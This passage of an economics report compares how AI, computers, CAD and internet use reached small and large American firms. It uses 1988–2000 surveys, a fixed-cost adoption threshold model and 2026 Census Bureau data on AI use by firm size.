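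None of this shows new firms taking customers from established ones. Gupta and colleagues use "incumbents" to mean startups that already existed. A rush of new firms also doesn't guarantee many strong ones. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users rank new products. Solo launches rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, but teams continued to dominate the top ranks.

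Esposito and Zhang found no sign of the shift in American payroll data through the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models had neither more job gains at new workplaces nor larger losses at continuing ones. They point out that slow diffusion and no effect would look the same at this stage. Payroll data is also a poor way to detect firms whose advantage is employing few people.

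Their historical figures give an idea of the usual pace. Firms that first hired in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. These firms mostly added jobs to the economy rather than replacing older firms. Total employment grew by 37 million over the period, and firms that existed before 1978 lost only 5.7 million jobs, about 8% of what they had started with. The new firms also included every new restaurant and garage, so only some of them can be attributed to computing.

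This partly supports the bypass argument, because new firms can drive growth without waiting for old ones to close. It gives less support to the idea that they will do so quickly. For this to take much less than Cowen's 30 years, AI would have to let firms grow much faster than they did in the computer era, and the evidence for that in 2026 comes from startups averaging about 11 employees.

### Where the two camps part

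Both camps can accept that AI will become very capable and that many organizations are slow. They disagree about four other things.

1. How far the past is a guide. Cowen relies on growth having stayed near 2%. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research institute, the economist Luis Garicano's interviewer replied that growth looks steady over the last 200 years but has accelerated over the much longer run of history. Garicano didn't rule out another acceleration. He thought several obstacles would delay it or slow it down.

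2. Whether AI lowers the cost of adopting it. Patel and Aschenbrenner expect most of the cost to disappear once AI can learn a job as a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it lies in rules, habits and responsibilities that no product can change. Low-capacity organizations are the best place to look for an answer, because they can least afford the cost as it stands.

3. How tightly sectors limit each other. Garicano's example, from biotechnology, is much like Cowen's about drug approval. Patel has a good reply to both, which is that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Better ideas would get more medicines out of the same number of trials. Amodei expects the trials themselves to go faster too, though he notes that even the Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

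4. Whether anyone can replace the laggards. A wholesaler can lose its customers to a rival, but a slow public body usually has no rival. Between countries there is more room for it. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, in which case slow adoption elsewhere would decide who fell behind and do little to hold back the leader.

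## How computers and the internet reached firms of different sizes

Small American firms got online only a few years after large ones. They took much longer to adopt computer tools that change how a business works, and with some of those tools they were not on course to catch up. Forecasters can therefore cite this history to argue that AI will spread quickly or that it will spread slowly.

Most of the evidence comes from one-off surveys that counted different things, so the comparisons are rough. Many surveys counted establishments, which are single locations such as a plant, shop or office, so a small establishment can belong to a large company.

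### Computers in factories

The U.S. Census Bureau mailed a survey about advanced manufacturing technology to 10,526 plants in 1988. The plants had at least 20 workers and made metal products, machinery, electrical and electronic equipment, transportation equipment or instruments. The form listed 17 technologies, and each plant ticked the ones it used.

*Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Dunne, 1991) compared the use of 17 technologies by plant size and found that all of them were more common in larger plants. Among plants with at least 500 workers, 86% used computer-aided design (CAD), in which engineers draw and test parts on a screen, compared with 34% of plants with 20 to 99 workers. Computers that controlled work on the factory floor were in 70% of the large plants and 21% of the small ones. Simple robots that move items from one place to another were in 44% of the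 large plants and 3% of the small ones.

Larger plants were still more likely to use these technologies when Dunne excluded plants that had told the survey a technology was inappropriate for their production process. The exclusion removed 20% to 40% of the sample, depending on the technology. It helps account for the possibility that small plants had less use for these tools, as a workshop that makes brackets to order might have nothing for a robot to do. If anything, it should have understated the gap between small and large plants, because a manager who has never looked into a technology may also call it inappropriate.

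The gap between small and large plants was wider for using five or more of the 17 technologies than for using at least one. Among small plants, 61% used at least one, compared with 94% of large plants, but only 13% of small plants used five or more, compared with 79% of large plants. A plant with five technologies didn't necessarily use them heavily, since a plant trying out one robot was counted the same as a plant that depended on fifty. But a plant with five had probably changed more of its work than a plant with one.

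Among small plants, 41% of those less than five years old used CAD, compared with 26% of those over 30 years old. This gives some support to the idea that new firms can bring in a technology without waiting for old ones to change. But size made much more difference than age. Plants over 30 years old with at least 500 workers were more than twice as likely to use CAD as new small plants.

The Census Bureau repeated the survey in 1993. In *Rural Manufacturing on the Crest of the Wave*, Gale found that plants with 20 to 99 workers used an average of 2.4 of the 17 technologies, plants with 100 to 499 workers used about 4.8, and larger plants used about 8. He also found that rural factories mostly weren't behind urban ones once he compared plants of similar size.

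Plants owned by companies with several plants also used more technologies, averaging 4.8 compared with 2.7 for plants that were a company's only site. Size explains some of this gap, since plants in larger companies tend to be larger. But in the 1988 data, Dunne found that plants in multi-plant companies were ahead even after he adjusted for size, age and industry. A plant with fifty workers and a big parent company can use the parent's engineers and money, so figures for small plants probably understate how far behind small independent firms were.

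### Technologies that plants gave up

Use of these technologies grew slowly between the 1988 and 1993 surveys. *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* (McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms, 1996) reports that the share of plants with at least one technology rose from 68% to about 75%, and the share with many of them rose from 23% to 29%. Computer-aided design grew fastest, from 39% of all plants in 1988 (implied by Dunne's figures for the five industries) to nearly 60% in 1993 (Gale). Some of the other technologies did not spread, and a few became less common.

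These totals hide a lot of movement in both directions. McGuckin and colleagues had complete data from both surveys for 1,708 plants. The average plant went from 4.0 technologies to 4.7, but added or dropped about four in the process. A third of the plants ended with fewer than they started with. Some of this movement is error, because two people filling in the same form five years apart may read it differently. The researchers thought some of it was real, and that plants were trying out technologies and rejecting some.

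If so, the logistic curve omits abandonment, since it assumes that organizations keep the technologies they adopt. The adoption rate may rise even while some disappointed users give up the technology, because new users outnumber them. The data can't show whether small plants gave up more often, because medium and large plants were overrepresented among the 1,708 plants.

Even CAD apparently never became universal. IndustryWeek's *2007 IW/MPI Census* (2007) found that just over half of American manufacturing plants used CAD or related engineering software, and that larger plants were still more likely to have it. This isn't evidence that use had fallen since 1993, because the 2007 survey covered all of manufacturing, including industries such as food processing that design fewer parts.

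### Computers in small offices

Most small firms are outside manufacturing, and the computers they used were usually desktops. *Financial Services Used by Small Businesses*, by Bitler, Robb and Wolken, describes a Federal Reserve survey of 3,561 firms with fewer than 500 workers. In 1998, about 15 years after affordable desktop computers went on sale, 71% of firms with up to four workers used a computer for business, as did 89% of those with five or more.

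Many of these firms used their computers for only a few things. *Small businesses and computers* (Bitler, 2001), a preliminary paper based on the same survey, counted how many of eight kinds of task each firm did by computer. About 24% of firms did none, 20% did one or two, 38% did three or four, and 19% did five or more. Over 60% kept their accounts by computer, but fewer than a third used one to manage inventory or to buy and sell online.

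Bitler also found that firms with computers seemed to have much higher sales and profits when she controlled only for the basic information that most business surveys collect. The difference disappeared across the full sample when she also controlled for how the firm was run and who owned it, including the owner's education and experience. So it seems that firms that were already doing well were more likely to have a computer. McGuckin and colleagues similarly thought that most of the link between technology and productivity in factories came from good plants adopting more technology. These results are a reason not to treat adoption by small firms as extra output, though they don't show that computers were useless.

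Computer use looks lower when measured by workers instead of firms, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses a computer. In *Main Street in the Digital Age*, a report for the US Commerce Department, Buckley and Montes (2002) used a household survey from late 1999 to measure use by workers. At employers with fewer than 25 workers, 31% of people regularly used a personal computer at work, compared with 45% at employers with 100 or more.

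Another 17% of people at small employers regularly used a computer elsewhere but not at work, compared with 14% at large employers. Some staff at small firms therefore knew how to use a computer but had none available at work, or had jobs that weren't organized to need one.

Small firms also spent less on computers and related equipment. In 1998, firms with fewer than 25 employees spent $367 per employee, while firms with at least 500 spent $1,147. Industry explains part of the difference, since small firms are common in construction and other trades that buy few computers. But there were large gaps within industries too. Wholesalers with 25 to 99 employees spent $529 per employee, while those with 500 or more spent $3,862, about seven times as much.

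Small firms bought less equipment of every kind, not just computers. Computers made up 17% of equipment spending at the smallest firms and 13% at the largest. Some small firms may also have paid an outside company to do their computing, which wouldn't appear in these figures.

In health care, computer use did not rise steadily with firm size. At employers with fewer than 25 workers, 43% of people regularly used a computer at work, nearly the same share as at employers with 100 or more. At those in between, only 32% did. Most of the smallest health care firms were doctors' and dentists' offices, which bought a fair amount of equipment, while many of the medium-sized ones were nursing homes, which bought very little. AI use among American businesses also dips at medium-sized firms, and differences in the kind of work done at each size could be part of the reason there too.

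### Getting online and using the internet deeply

The internet spread differently from computers. Buckley and Montes cite a 2000 Census Bureau survey of about 39,000 manufacturing plants. Internet access was available at 95% of plants with at least 500 workers, 85% of those with 50 to 99, and 76% of those with 20 to 49. Only 47% of plants with one to four workers had it, though this figure is less certain because the survey included few very small plants.

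The gap in internet access between plants with 20 to 99 workers and the largest plants was between 10 and 19 percentage points, compared with a gap of 52 points for computer-aided design in 1988. Small plants with internet access also gave it to a larger share of their workers than large plants did.

In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) measured basic and deeper internet use separately, using data that a market research company had collected up to the end of 2000 on 86,879 American business establishments with at least 100 workers. Basic use meant any internet access, even if only for email or browsing. Deeper use meant that an establishment had committed to at least two substantial projects that used the internet in its operations, such as online purchasing, online customer service, or internet-based software that runs orders, stock and accounts together. An establishment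 with only email and a simple web page would not have qualified as a deeper user.

They estimated that 88.6% of these establishments made basic use of the internet and 12.6% made deeper use of it. So only about one in seven of the establishments that were online had rebuilt any substantial part of their work around the internet. Also counting establishments that were only experimenting raised the figure for deeper use to 23.2%.

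Forman and colleagues thought the internet had reached a wide range of industries faster than any earlier major technology, including electricity and the telephone. They attributed the difference between the two kinds of use to co-invention. Email worked for nearly any business as soon as it arrived, but online purchasing might need new security, new links between computers and a new procedure for approving orders.

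They didn't study establishments with fewer than 100 workers, noting that earlier research had found that very small establishments rarely invested in the deeper uses. The rate among small firms in 2000 was therefore presumably well below 12.6%. Far more small firms had internet access. Buckley and Montes cite a 2001 survey by the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet, which found that about 67% of firms with up to 25 employees were online.

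The industries that used the internet deeply were mostly the ones that had led in computing twenty years earlier. In the media, telecommunications and data-processing industry, 26.8% of establishments were deep users, compared with 5.6% in restaurants and bars. Wholesale trade was one exception. Wholesalers had used computers relatively little around 1980, but by 2000 they were near the top for deep internet use. Forman and colleagues suggest that the internet helped businesses coordinate shipments, which had been hard to do electronically before. An industry that was slow to adopt one technology can therefore still be among the first to adopt a more suitable one.

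### How many years behind

An adoption lag in years is harder to work out than a gap in percentage points, because it requires knowing when large firms and small firms each reached the same level of adoption. None of these surveys followed firms of each size long enough to show this.

In 1988, the share of small plants using CAD was 52 percentage points below the share of large plants. Use among all plants rose by about 20 points over the next five years, or 4 points a year. At that pace, small plants would have needed very roughly 13 years to reach the large plants' 1988 level. Using the logistic curve instead of a straight line gives about 15 years.

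The same method works for personal computers if the pace of adoption is taken from Bitler's figures for all workers. About 25% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984 and almost 50% did in 1997, a rise of nearly 2 points a year. At that rate, the 14.5-point gap between small and large employers in 1999 amounted to seven or eight years of growth.

By 2000, 47% of the smallest plants had internet access. Large plants could not have reached that level much before 1995, because businesses could hardly use the internet until then. The smallest plants were therefore no more than about five years behind at that level, and probably less.

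| Technology and year | Small | Large | Estimated lag | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 2000 | 47% of plants with 1–4 workers | 95% of plants with 500 or more | 5 years at most | Buckley and Montes |
| Regular use of a personal computer at work, 1999 | 31% of workers at employers with under 25 | 45% of workers at employers with 100 or more | 7–8 years | Buckley and Montes |
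| Computer-aided design, 1988 | 34% of plants with 20–99 workers | 86% of plants with 500 or more | 13–15 years | Dunne |
| Numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions, 1988 | 34% of plants with 20–99 workers | 74% of plants with 500 or more | Over 20 years | Dunne |
| Five or more of 17 factory technologies, 1988 | 13% of plants with 20–99 workers | 79% of plants with 500 or more | Over 50 years | Dunne |

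The last lag means that small plants, as a group, were not on course to use these technologies as widely as large ones before newer technologies replaced them. It is not a forecast, because nobody would still be installing the factory equipment of 1988 in 2040. In terms of the logistic curve, small plants seem to have been heading for a lower final level, so more time would not have closed the gap.

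Even the estimate for CAD may be too short. It implies that small plants in the five industries would have reached 86% between 2001 and 2003. The 2007 figure of just over half for all manufacturing plants is hard to compare, but it doesn't suggest that small plants had reached that level.

The lags are longer for technologies that require more changes to the work, which fits the distinction between access and deep use. But the internet spread so quickly partly because most small firms in the late 1990s already had a computer and a telephone line, and could get online cheaply. Computers themselves had taken many years to reach those firms, so the comparison is a little unfair to the older technologies.

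An AI chatbot has the same advantage, since it runs on computers and internet connections that most firms already have. The history of internet access is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon somebody in a small firm will first use AI. AI that handles a firm's orders and invoices is better compared to the deeper uses of the internet and the factory technologies, both of which spread slowly even among larger businesses.

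### Large organizations that moved slowly

Large firms were not always the first to adopt new computing technology. In the early 1990s, many of them ran their main software on mainframes, which are large central computers. A newer arrangement, client-server computing, divided the work between desktop machines and smaller shared computers on a network. In a study published in 1996, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein found that large mainframe users with complex systems were slow to switch to it.

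As Forman and colleagues summarize the results, the cost of co-invention outweighed the benefits of switching for many organizations that had long depended on processing information. This delayed or prevented large-scale adoption in many industries, except among scientific and engineering users.

An insurance company might have handled all its policies, claims and bills with mainframe programs that its staff had been adding to for twenty years. The new machines might be cheaper and easier to use, but the company could not move its billing without also moving the records that billing relied on. It would have to rewrite the programs, check that no customer's policy had gone missing, and retrain the clerks, all while continuing to pay claims. But an engineer who used a mainframe to calculate the stress on a beam could move that calculation to a smaller machine without changing anything else.

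The insurance company was slow because it relied so heavily on the previous technology, even though it had enough money and technical staff. A small insurance broker with no mainframe could have bought a few networked computers without converting anything. This is a precedent for Costa's suggestion that very small organizations with simple data may have less to overcome when they adopt AI.

The study compared mainframe users only with each other, however, so it doesn't show that small firms moved to networked computers sooner. The factory survey is evidence that they didn't, at least in manufacturing. In 1988, 52% of the largest plants had a local network on the factory floor, compared with 13% of the small ones.

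These findings are compatible if large organizations are quick to add a technology but slow to replace one. A factory could install a network beside its existing machines, but an insurer had to take apart a system that it used every day. A large insurer might then be slower than a small one to adopt an AI system that takes over claims processing, because that system is a replacement, whereas a tool that helps staff draft letters is an addition. Amodei's example of old software that gets in the way of a new programming tool is a mild case of the same problem.

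### What the surveys miss

The gap between small and large firms can narrow without any small firm adopting anything. Suppose 34 of 100 small plants use CAD, and 20 of the other 66 close. The share of small plants that use CAD rises from 34% to 42.5%, although no additional plant has adopted it. Dunne raised this possibility when he compared plants of different ages, since the old plants in his data were the ones that had survived. None of the surveys shows how much of the rise in adoption came from closures. This affects what the history implies for AI, because if the laggards closed, the economy caught up by replacing them, and they never adopted the technology.

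Changes in definitions also make surveys hard to compare. Almost 50% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1997 according to one government survey, but only 41% did in 1999 according to another. Computer use did not fall in those two years. The later survey asked whether people regularly used a personal computer, which left out occasional users and people who worked on mainframes. The estimate of seven or eight years for personal computers combines the pace of adoption from the first survey with the gap from the second, so it could easily be wrong by a few years. The Federal Reserve survey can't be used to check it, because its previous round, in 1993, had no question about computers.

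The most serious omission is the smallest firms. The factory surveys left out plants with fewer than 20 workers, and Forman and colleagues left out establishments with fewer than 100. But according to Bitler and colleagues, about 92% of firms with under 500 workers in 1998 had fewer than 20, and 64% had fewer than five. Even the smallest plants in the factory surveys were therefore larger than most American businesses. The Federal Reserve survey did include tiny firms, but it drew its sample from Dun & Bradstreet's list of businesses, which a firm usually got onto when somebody asked for its credit rating. Bitler and colleagues warn that the survey may have missed some of the smallest and youngest firms as a result.

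## Why small organizations adopt late, and whether AI removes the causes

Setting up a new technology takes a small organization nearly as much work as a large one, but the small one has fewer workers who benefit. This is the best-supported explanation for late adoption. Whether AI shortens the lag depends on how much of that work it removes and how quickly the rest gets easier.

### Fixed costs and co-invention

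A cost is fixed if it doesn't grow with the size of the organization. A factory that adopts CAD has to choose a system, convert its old drawings and change how drawings reach the machine operators. A plant with 50 workers and a plant with 1,000 each do most of this once, but the larger plant spreads the cost over about twenty times as much output.

*Noncapital Investment Costs and the Adoption of CAD and CNC* (Astebro 2002) tested four explanations for why larger American metalworking plants were more likely to use CAD and computer-controlled machine tools: the spreading of non-equipment costs, equipment replacement, risk aversion, and learning. It found support only for the first. Cheaper machines alone would therefore probably have done little to help small plants catch up.

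Astebro also found that the size of the parent company made no difference once he controlled for the size of the plant. The evidence conflicts, because Dunne had found plants in multi-plant companies ahead even after a similar adjustment. If Astebro is right, a parent's engineers don't help a small plant much, because the plant's own staff still have to learn the technology.

Astebro later argued in *Sunk Costs and the Depth and Probability of Technology Adoption* (2004) that these learning costs are lumpy, meaning that a plant can't pay for a tenth of the learning and get a tenth of the benefit. The costs affected both whether plants adopted the technology and how much they used it. This fits the 1988 factory survey, where the gap between small and large plants was widest in the use of many technologies at once.

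Equipment was a small part of the cost of computing too. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, put hardware at a fifth to a quarter of a typical central computing facility's budget. They studied large sites, so the share in a small office may have differed. They also tested and rejected popular explanations for the slow move away from mainframes, such as dependence on one vendor and obstruction by computing departments. The cost of co-invention fitted the data better, and off-the-shelf software tools could not easily reduce it.

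### A threshold for adoption

A simple model shows how falling costs reach smaller firms. Suppose AI is worth b dollars a year to a firm for each of its workers, and using it costs F dollars a year whatever the firm's size. A firm with s workers gains from adopting when

b × s ≥ F

The smallest firm that gains from adopting AI has F/b workers, where F is the fixed cost of setting it up and b is the benefit per worker. If F is $100,000 and b is $1,000, that is 100 workers. As AI gets easier to set up and more useful, F falls and b rises, so smaller firms start to gain. If b/F grows at a continuous annual rate g, the threshold shrinks in proportion to exp(-gt), and a firm with 10 workers starts to gain ln(100)/g years, or about 4.6/g, after a firm with 1,000.

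| Growth of b/F | Lag of a firm 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 (22% a year) | 11.5 years | 23 years | 34.5 years |
| g = 0.5 (65% a year) | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 13.8 years |
| g = 1 (172% a year) | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

We can roughly estimate g from the lags for earlier technologies. If the typical small plant in the 1988 survey had 40 workers and the typical large one had 1,000, a lag of 13 to 15 years for CAD implies that g was between 0.21 and 0.25. For internet access, the smallest plants were at most five years behind. If they typically had two workers, g was at least 1.2. These plant sizes are guesses, but the estimates don't depend on them much. Doubling the size ratio for CAD only raises g to between 0.26 and 0.30.

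A one-time cut in costs does not reduce the lag between large and small firms. If equipment made up a quarter of F and became free, b/F would rise by a third. At g = 0.2, every firm would adopt 1.4 years sooner, but the firm with 10 workers would still be 23 years behind the firm with 1,000. The lag shrinks only if b/F keeps growing at a faster rate, or if costs fall more for small firms than for large ones.

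Some costs may never fall. Someone at the firm has to approve what an AI system may do, answer for its mistakes and retrain staff when it changes. Suppose this takes 100 hours a year of the owner's time, worth $100 an hour, so that $10,000 of F is permanent. The rest of F starts at $1 million a year and falls at g = 1, while b stays at $2,000 per worker. Without the permanent part, the threshold would fall from 500 workers to five in 4.6 years. With it, the threshold is still 10 workers after 4.6 years, and it approaches five but never reaches it.

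More generally, if the permanent cost is R and the benefit per worker levels off at B, firms with fewer than R/B workers never adopt, which would leave a permanent gap. Because most firms are tiny, this could exclude a large share of firms but a much smaller share of workers.

The model leaves out the possibility that setup will get cheaper, which is a reason to wait. Suppose a tool is worth $8,000 a year to a small firm, and setting it up costs $20,000 today but $10,000 next year. Waiting a year loses $8,000 and saves $10,000, so the firm should wait. A firm ten times larger with the same setup costs would lose $80,000 by waiting, so it should buy now. By lowering setup costs, rapid progress in AI can give a small firm a good reason to put off a tool that is already worth having. Risk is another reason to wait. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical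 work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption of a potentially harmful technology is best, because people can learn about the dangers before every industry depends on it.

### Knowledge and management

Two firms of the same size can face very different values of F, partly because they differ in what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity. Firms that skipped the previous technology have less knowledge to build on and may therefore pay more for the next.

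McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Those plants also tended to use cloud computing and software that makes predictions from data, but AI use was not linked to having older on-site computer systems. Larger plants and plants with more structured production management, such as regular tracking of targets, were more likely to use AI, while plants that had previously been more productive were not. The researchers conclude that a lack of organizational readiness is a major barrier to adoption.

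Their longer paper on the same survey, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that plants that tied pay to production targets and quickly dismissed or moved poor performers used less AI, which complicates the idea that good management leads to more AI use. Asked what prevented or delayed AI use, about 43% of plant managers named cost, 28% difficulty finding a use for it, 12% a lack of expertise and 9% employees' attitudes. Only about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards, which suggests that regulation is not the main obstacle everywhere. These results may not apply to other settings, such as hospitals, or to AI adoption since ChatGPT, which was released after the survey.

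In a small firm, the manager who has to find a use for AI is often the owner. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich, 2026) describes firms where the owner's beliefs about technology and risk largely decide what gets bought, few staff specialize, and outside vendors supply most of the technical skill. The paper is a framework based on earlier research and contains no new data. It does identify a demand on the owner's time that is hard to share, since a sole owner who works on an AI project has less time for the rest of the business.

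Large companies can hire people who have already helped another business adopt AI. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI specialists moving into 3,502 American public companies. Companies that hired from employers with more AI specialists had slightly higher sales for the same inputs. The gain came mainly from specialists who had worked at firms that had flat hierarchies or regularly ran experiments. The researchers think specialists at such firms have broader jobs and learn how to make AI work in a business, which they can then do for a new employer.

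The finding about flat hierarchies is weaker than it looks because the measure of flatness mostly reflects company size. Wang and colleagues divide a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 20 employees and four levels scores five. The result may therefore mean that people from very large companies bring the most useful experience.

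Either way, small firms can't easily learn like this. AI specialists were about 0.2% of the workers in the data, so a firm with the average share would need 500 employees to have one. A smaller firm can pay a consultant for a few days, but much of what the consultant learns about the firm leaves with them.

### The dip before the gain

Even a firm that can afford the set-up may look less productive for a while. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains that measured productivity can fall while a firm builds valuable assets that the statistics don't count as output. For example, the staff of a plumbing wholesaler might spend months cleaning up the parts catalogue.

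Later the error reverses. The catalogue helps the firm sell more, and since nobody recorded the investment, statisticians count the extra sales as a jump in productivity. Measured productivity growth is too low at first and then too high, which gives the J shape. The error disappears once the firm's spending on such assets and its stock of them stabilize.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate these hidden assets across the economy. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, some of the difference probably reflects training and new procedures that came with its computers. Adjusting for such assets put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was small but growing. Most small firms have no share price, so the method can't measure their hidden assets directly.

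McElheran and colleagues found that the productivity dip in American factories was partly real. Plants that used AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. In a simple comparison, a plant one standard deviation higher on their AI index produced 1.33% less from the same inputs. A second method estimated a loss of about 44% for plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise on site. The researchers don't treat the 44% figure as typical of all adopters. It also relies on managers' answers about whether a lack of expertise had held them back, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

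Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their productivity decline was linked to dropping management routines that had worked well. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher on the AI index had about 2% faster labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. A new small firm has few routines to lose and may get through the productivity dip easily, but an old family workshop could have established routines and very little cash. The growth figures cover only businesses that survived.

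Yu and colleagues found that profits followed a J-curve as the large American companies in the S&P 500 moved from no AI to deep use, but they found no difference in revenue per employee. They had a language model score each company's annual reports, so the results partly depend on how companies describe themselves. By 2025, 11% of these companies had built AI deeply into their business. All of them can afford equipment and specialists, so a lack of money can't be the only thing that delays deep use.

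### What AI changes

The clearest change is that a firm no longer has to build its own model. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and others, which found that most possible uses were not worthwhile if each firm had to build its own. The developer of a general model spreads that cost over all its customers. This helps small firms most, because few could have paid for their own model. Cost was the most common barrier in the 2021 factory survey, and much of that barrier may since have gone.

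Delivering AI inside software that a firm already uses removes more of the work. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), Fang, Yuan and colleagues ran experiments on an online retail platform that built generative AI into seven parts of its business, including customer service, advertising and services for sellers. Sales rose in most of them, by as much as 16.3%, with no detectable effect in the others. The gains depended on how much AI improved on what the platform was already doing. The platform did the integration once, so even a seller working alone could benefit without setting anything up. But a platform can only do this for work that passes through its own systems, and it may charge for it.

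Other products need a lot of data and work from the buyer. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors. KPMG gave it records of past software projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Much of the work was choosing which of three million documents to give the assistant. A small consultancy could buy the same assistant but would have far fewer past projects to give it.

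AI can help with poor records if the information was recorded somewhere. A model that reads scanned pages makes forty years of paper planning files much easier to use. It can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as how a roofer decides what to charge for a difficult job. Some of the problem lies outside the firm. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), which uses data on Chinese listed companies, argues that how much a firm gains from AI depends on whether its whole field has usable and compatible data.

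AI agents could go further than any earlier tool because they might do some of the co-invention. If an agent can learn how a firm works from its files and messages, as Patel expects, it could connect the ordering system to the stock records and test the result. If agents get steadily better at this, F could fall quickly for years, and small firms might catch up as fast as they did with internet access.

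There isn't yet much evidence of this from ordinary firms. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), who all worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, studied organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for managed workplaces. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at organizations that already had it in June 2025. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers, which suggests that use can grow quickly once an organization has finished setting it up, though longer answers would also raise the total. Nearly all of the text came from ordinary chat, so the data don't show whether agents reduce the work of integration.

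Listed American companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research and administration than those that didn't, as we would expect if absorptive capacity still matters. But some of the companies counted as non-adopters may have been using a rival product.

Agents also create some work. Before an agent can change a firm's records, someone has to decide which records it may see and what it may do without asking. The agent can write the settings, but letting it choose its own permissions would be unwise. Costa cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI lacked single sign-on, which lets a company control access to its systems through one login. Many firms have evidently started using AI without finishing the security work. That may be tolerable when a clerk uses AI to draft emails, but it is much riskier when an agent can pay invoices.

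Fear of mistakes may matter more for AI than it did for machine tools, where Astebro found no support for risk aversion as a cause. A machine tool follows its program, but an AI agent might promise a customer a price nobody at the firm approved. A large company can absorb a loss that would close a small one. Vendors could reduce this problem by accepting liability for their agents' errors. They would then include the cost in a price that rises with use, so a small firm would pay only a small amount.

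The need for management attention is the hardest cause of late adoption to remove, although information can reduce it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The largest revenue gains were in the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup probably gained much less than the average.

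Examples like these cost almost nothing to copy, and an AI system could pick out the ones that suit a particular business. Founders of fast-growing startups are already looking for ways to change how they work, but a dentist with patients booked all week would still have to find time to read the examples, choose one and persuade the receptionist to try it.

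## How AI use differs by firm size

By the autumn of 2026, about 41% of American firms with 250 or more employees were using AI, compared with 23% of firms with one to four. By this measure, the smallest firms are a little over a year behind the largest, a much shorter lag than they had with computers. But the measure counts any use at all, and most firms that use AI, large or small, use it for only a few things.

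### The latest American figures

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its panel, so each business receives it roughly every twelve weeks. One question is whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions."

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026 for each size of firm:

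| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

A firm with three workers is about as likely to use AI as a firm with 40, and the rate rises with size only above about 50 employees. If the fixed cost of getting started were still a serious obstacle, the rate should rise steadily with size, so that cost must be close to zero for many tiny firms. Young firms are also keen users of AI and tend to be small, which could be raising the rate among the smallest firms.

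The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. At the end of that period, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees.

AI use among small firms has risen since then. Kent Applied, a consultancy that tabulates the Census data, reports in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* that use among all firms with employees rose from 19.8% in mid-April to 24.6% in early October. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so larger firms alone could hardly have produced a rise of nearly five percentage points.

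The gap between large firms and all firms is still widening in percentage points. Large firms' six-survey average rose from around 30% in late January to 40.7% in early October, while the average for all firms rose from 17.9% to 23.3%, so the difference grew from 12 points to 17. The proportional increases were similar, at about 36% and 30%. The gap would also widen for a time if small firms were following the same path as large ones with a fixed delay, so the widening doesn't show that small firms will stay behind permanently.

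The estimated lag of a little over a year assumes that large firms rose from the smallest firms' current level, 23%, to their own at their recent pace of about 1.3 percentage points a month, which would have taken 13 or 14 months. The true lag could be longer, because large firms passed 23% before the Bureau started asking the current question and may have been adopting AI more slowly then.

Firms have predicted their own AI use a few months ahead fairly accurately. Around the start of 2026, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and by July about 21.5% were.

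### Industry and size

A firm's industry affects its use of AI more than its number of employees does. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reached this conclusion from the accounts of businesses that use Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software. More than half of them were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Small businesses lagged behind medium and large ones, but the differences between industries were much larger.

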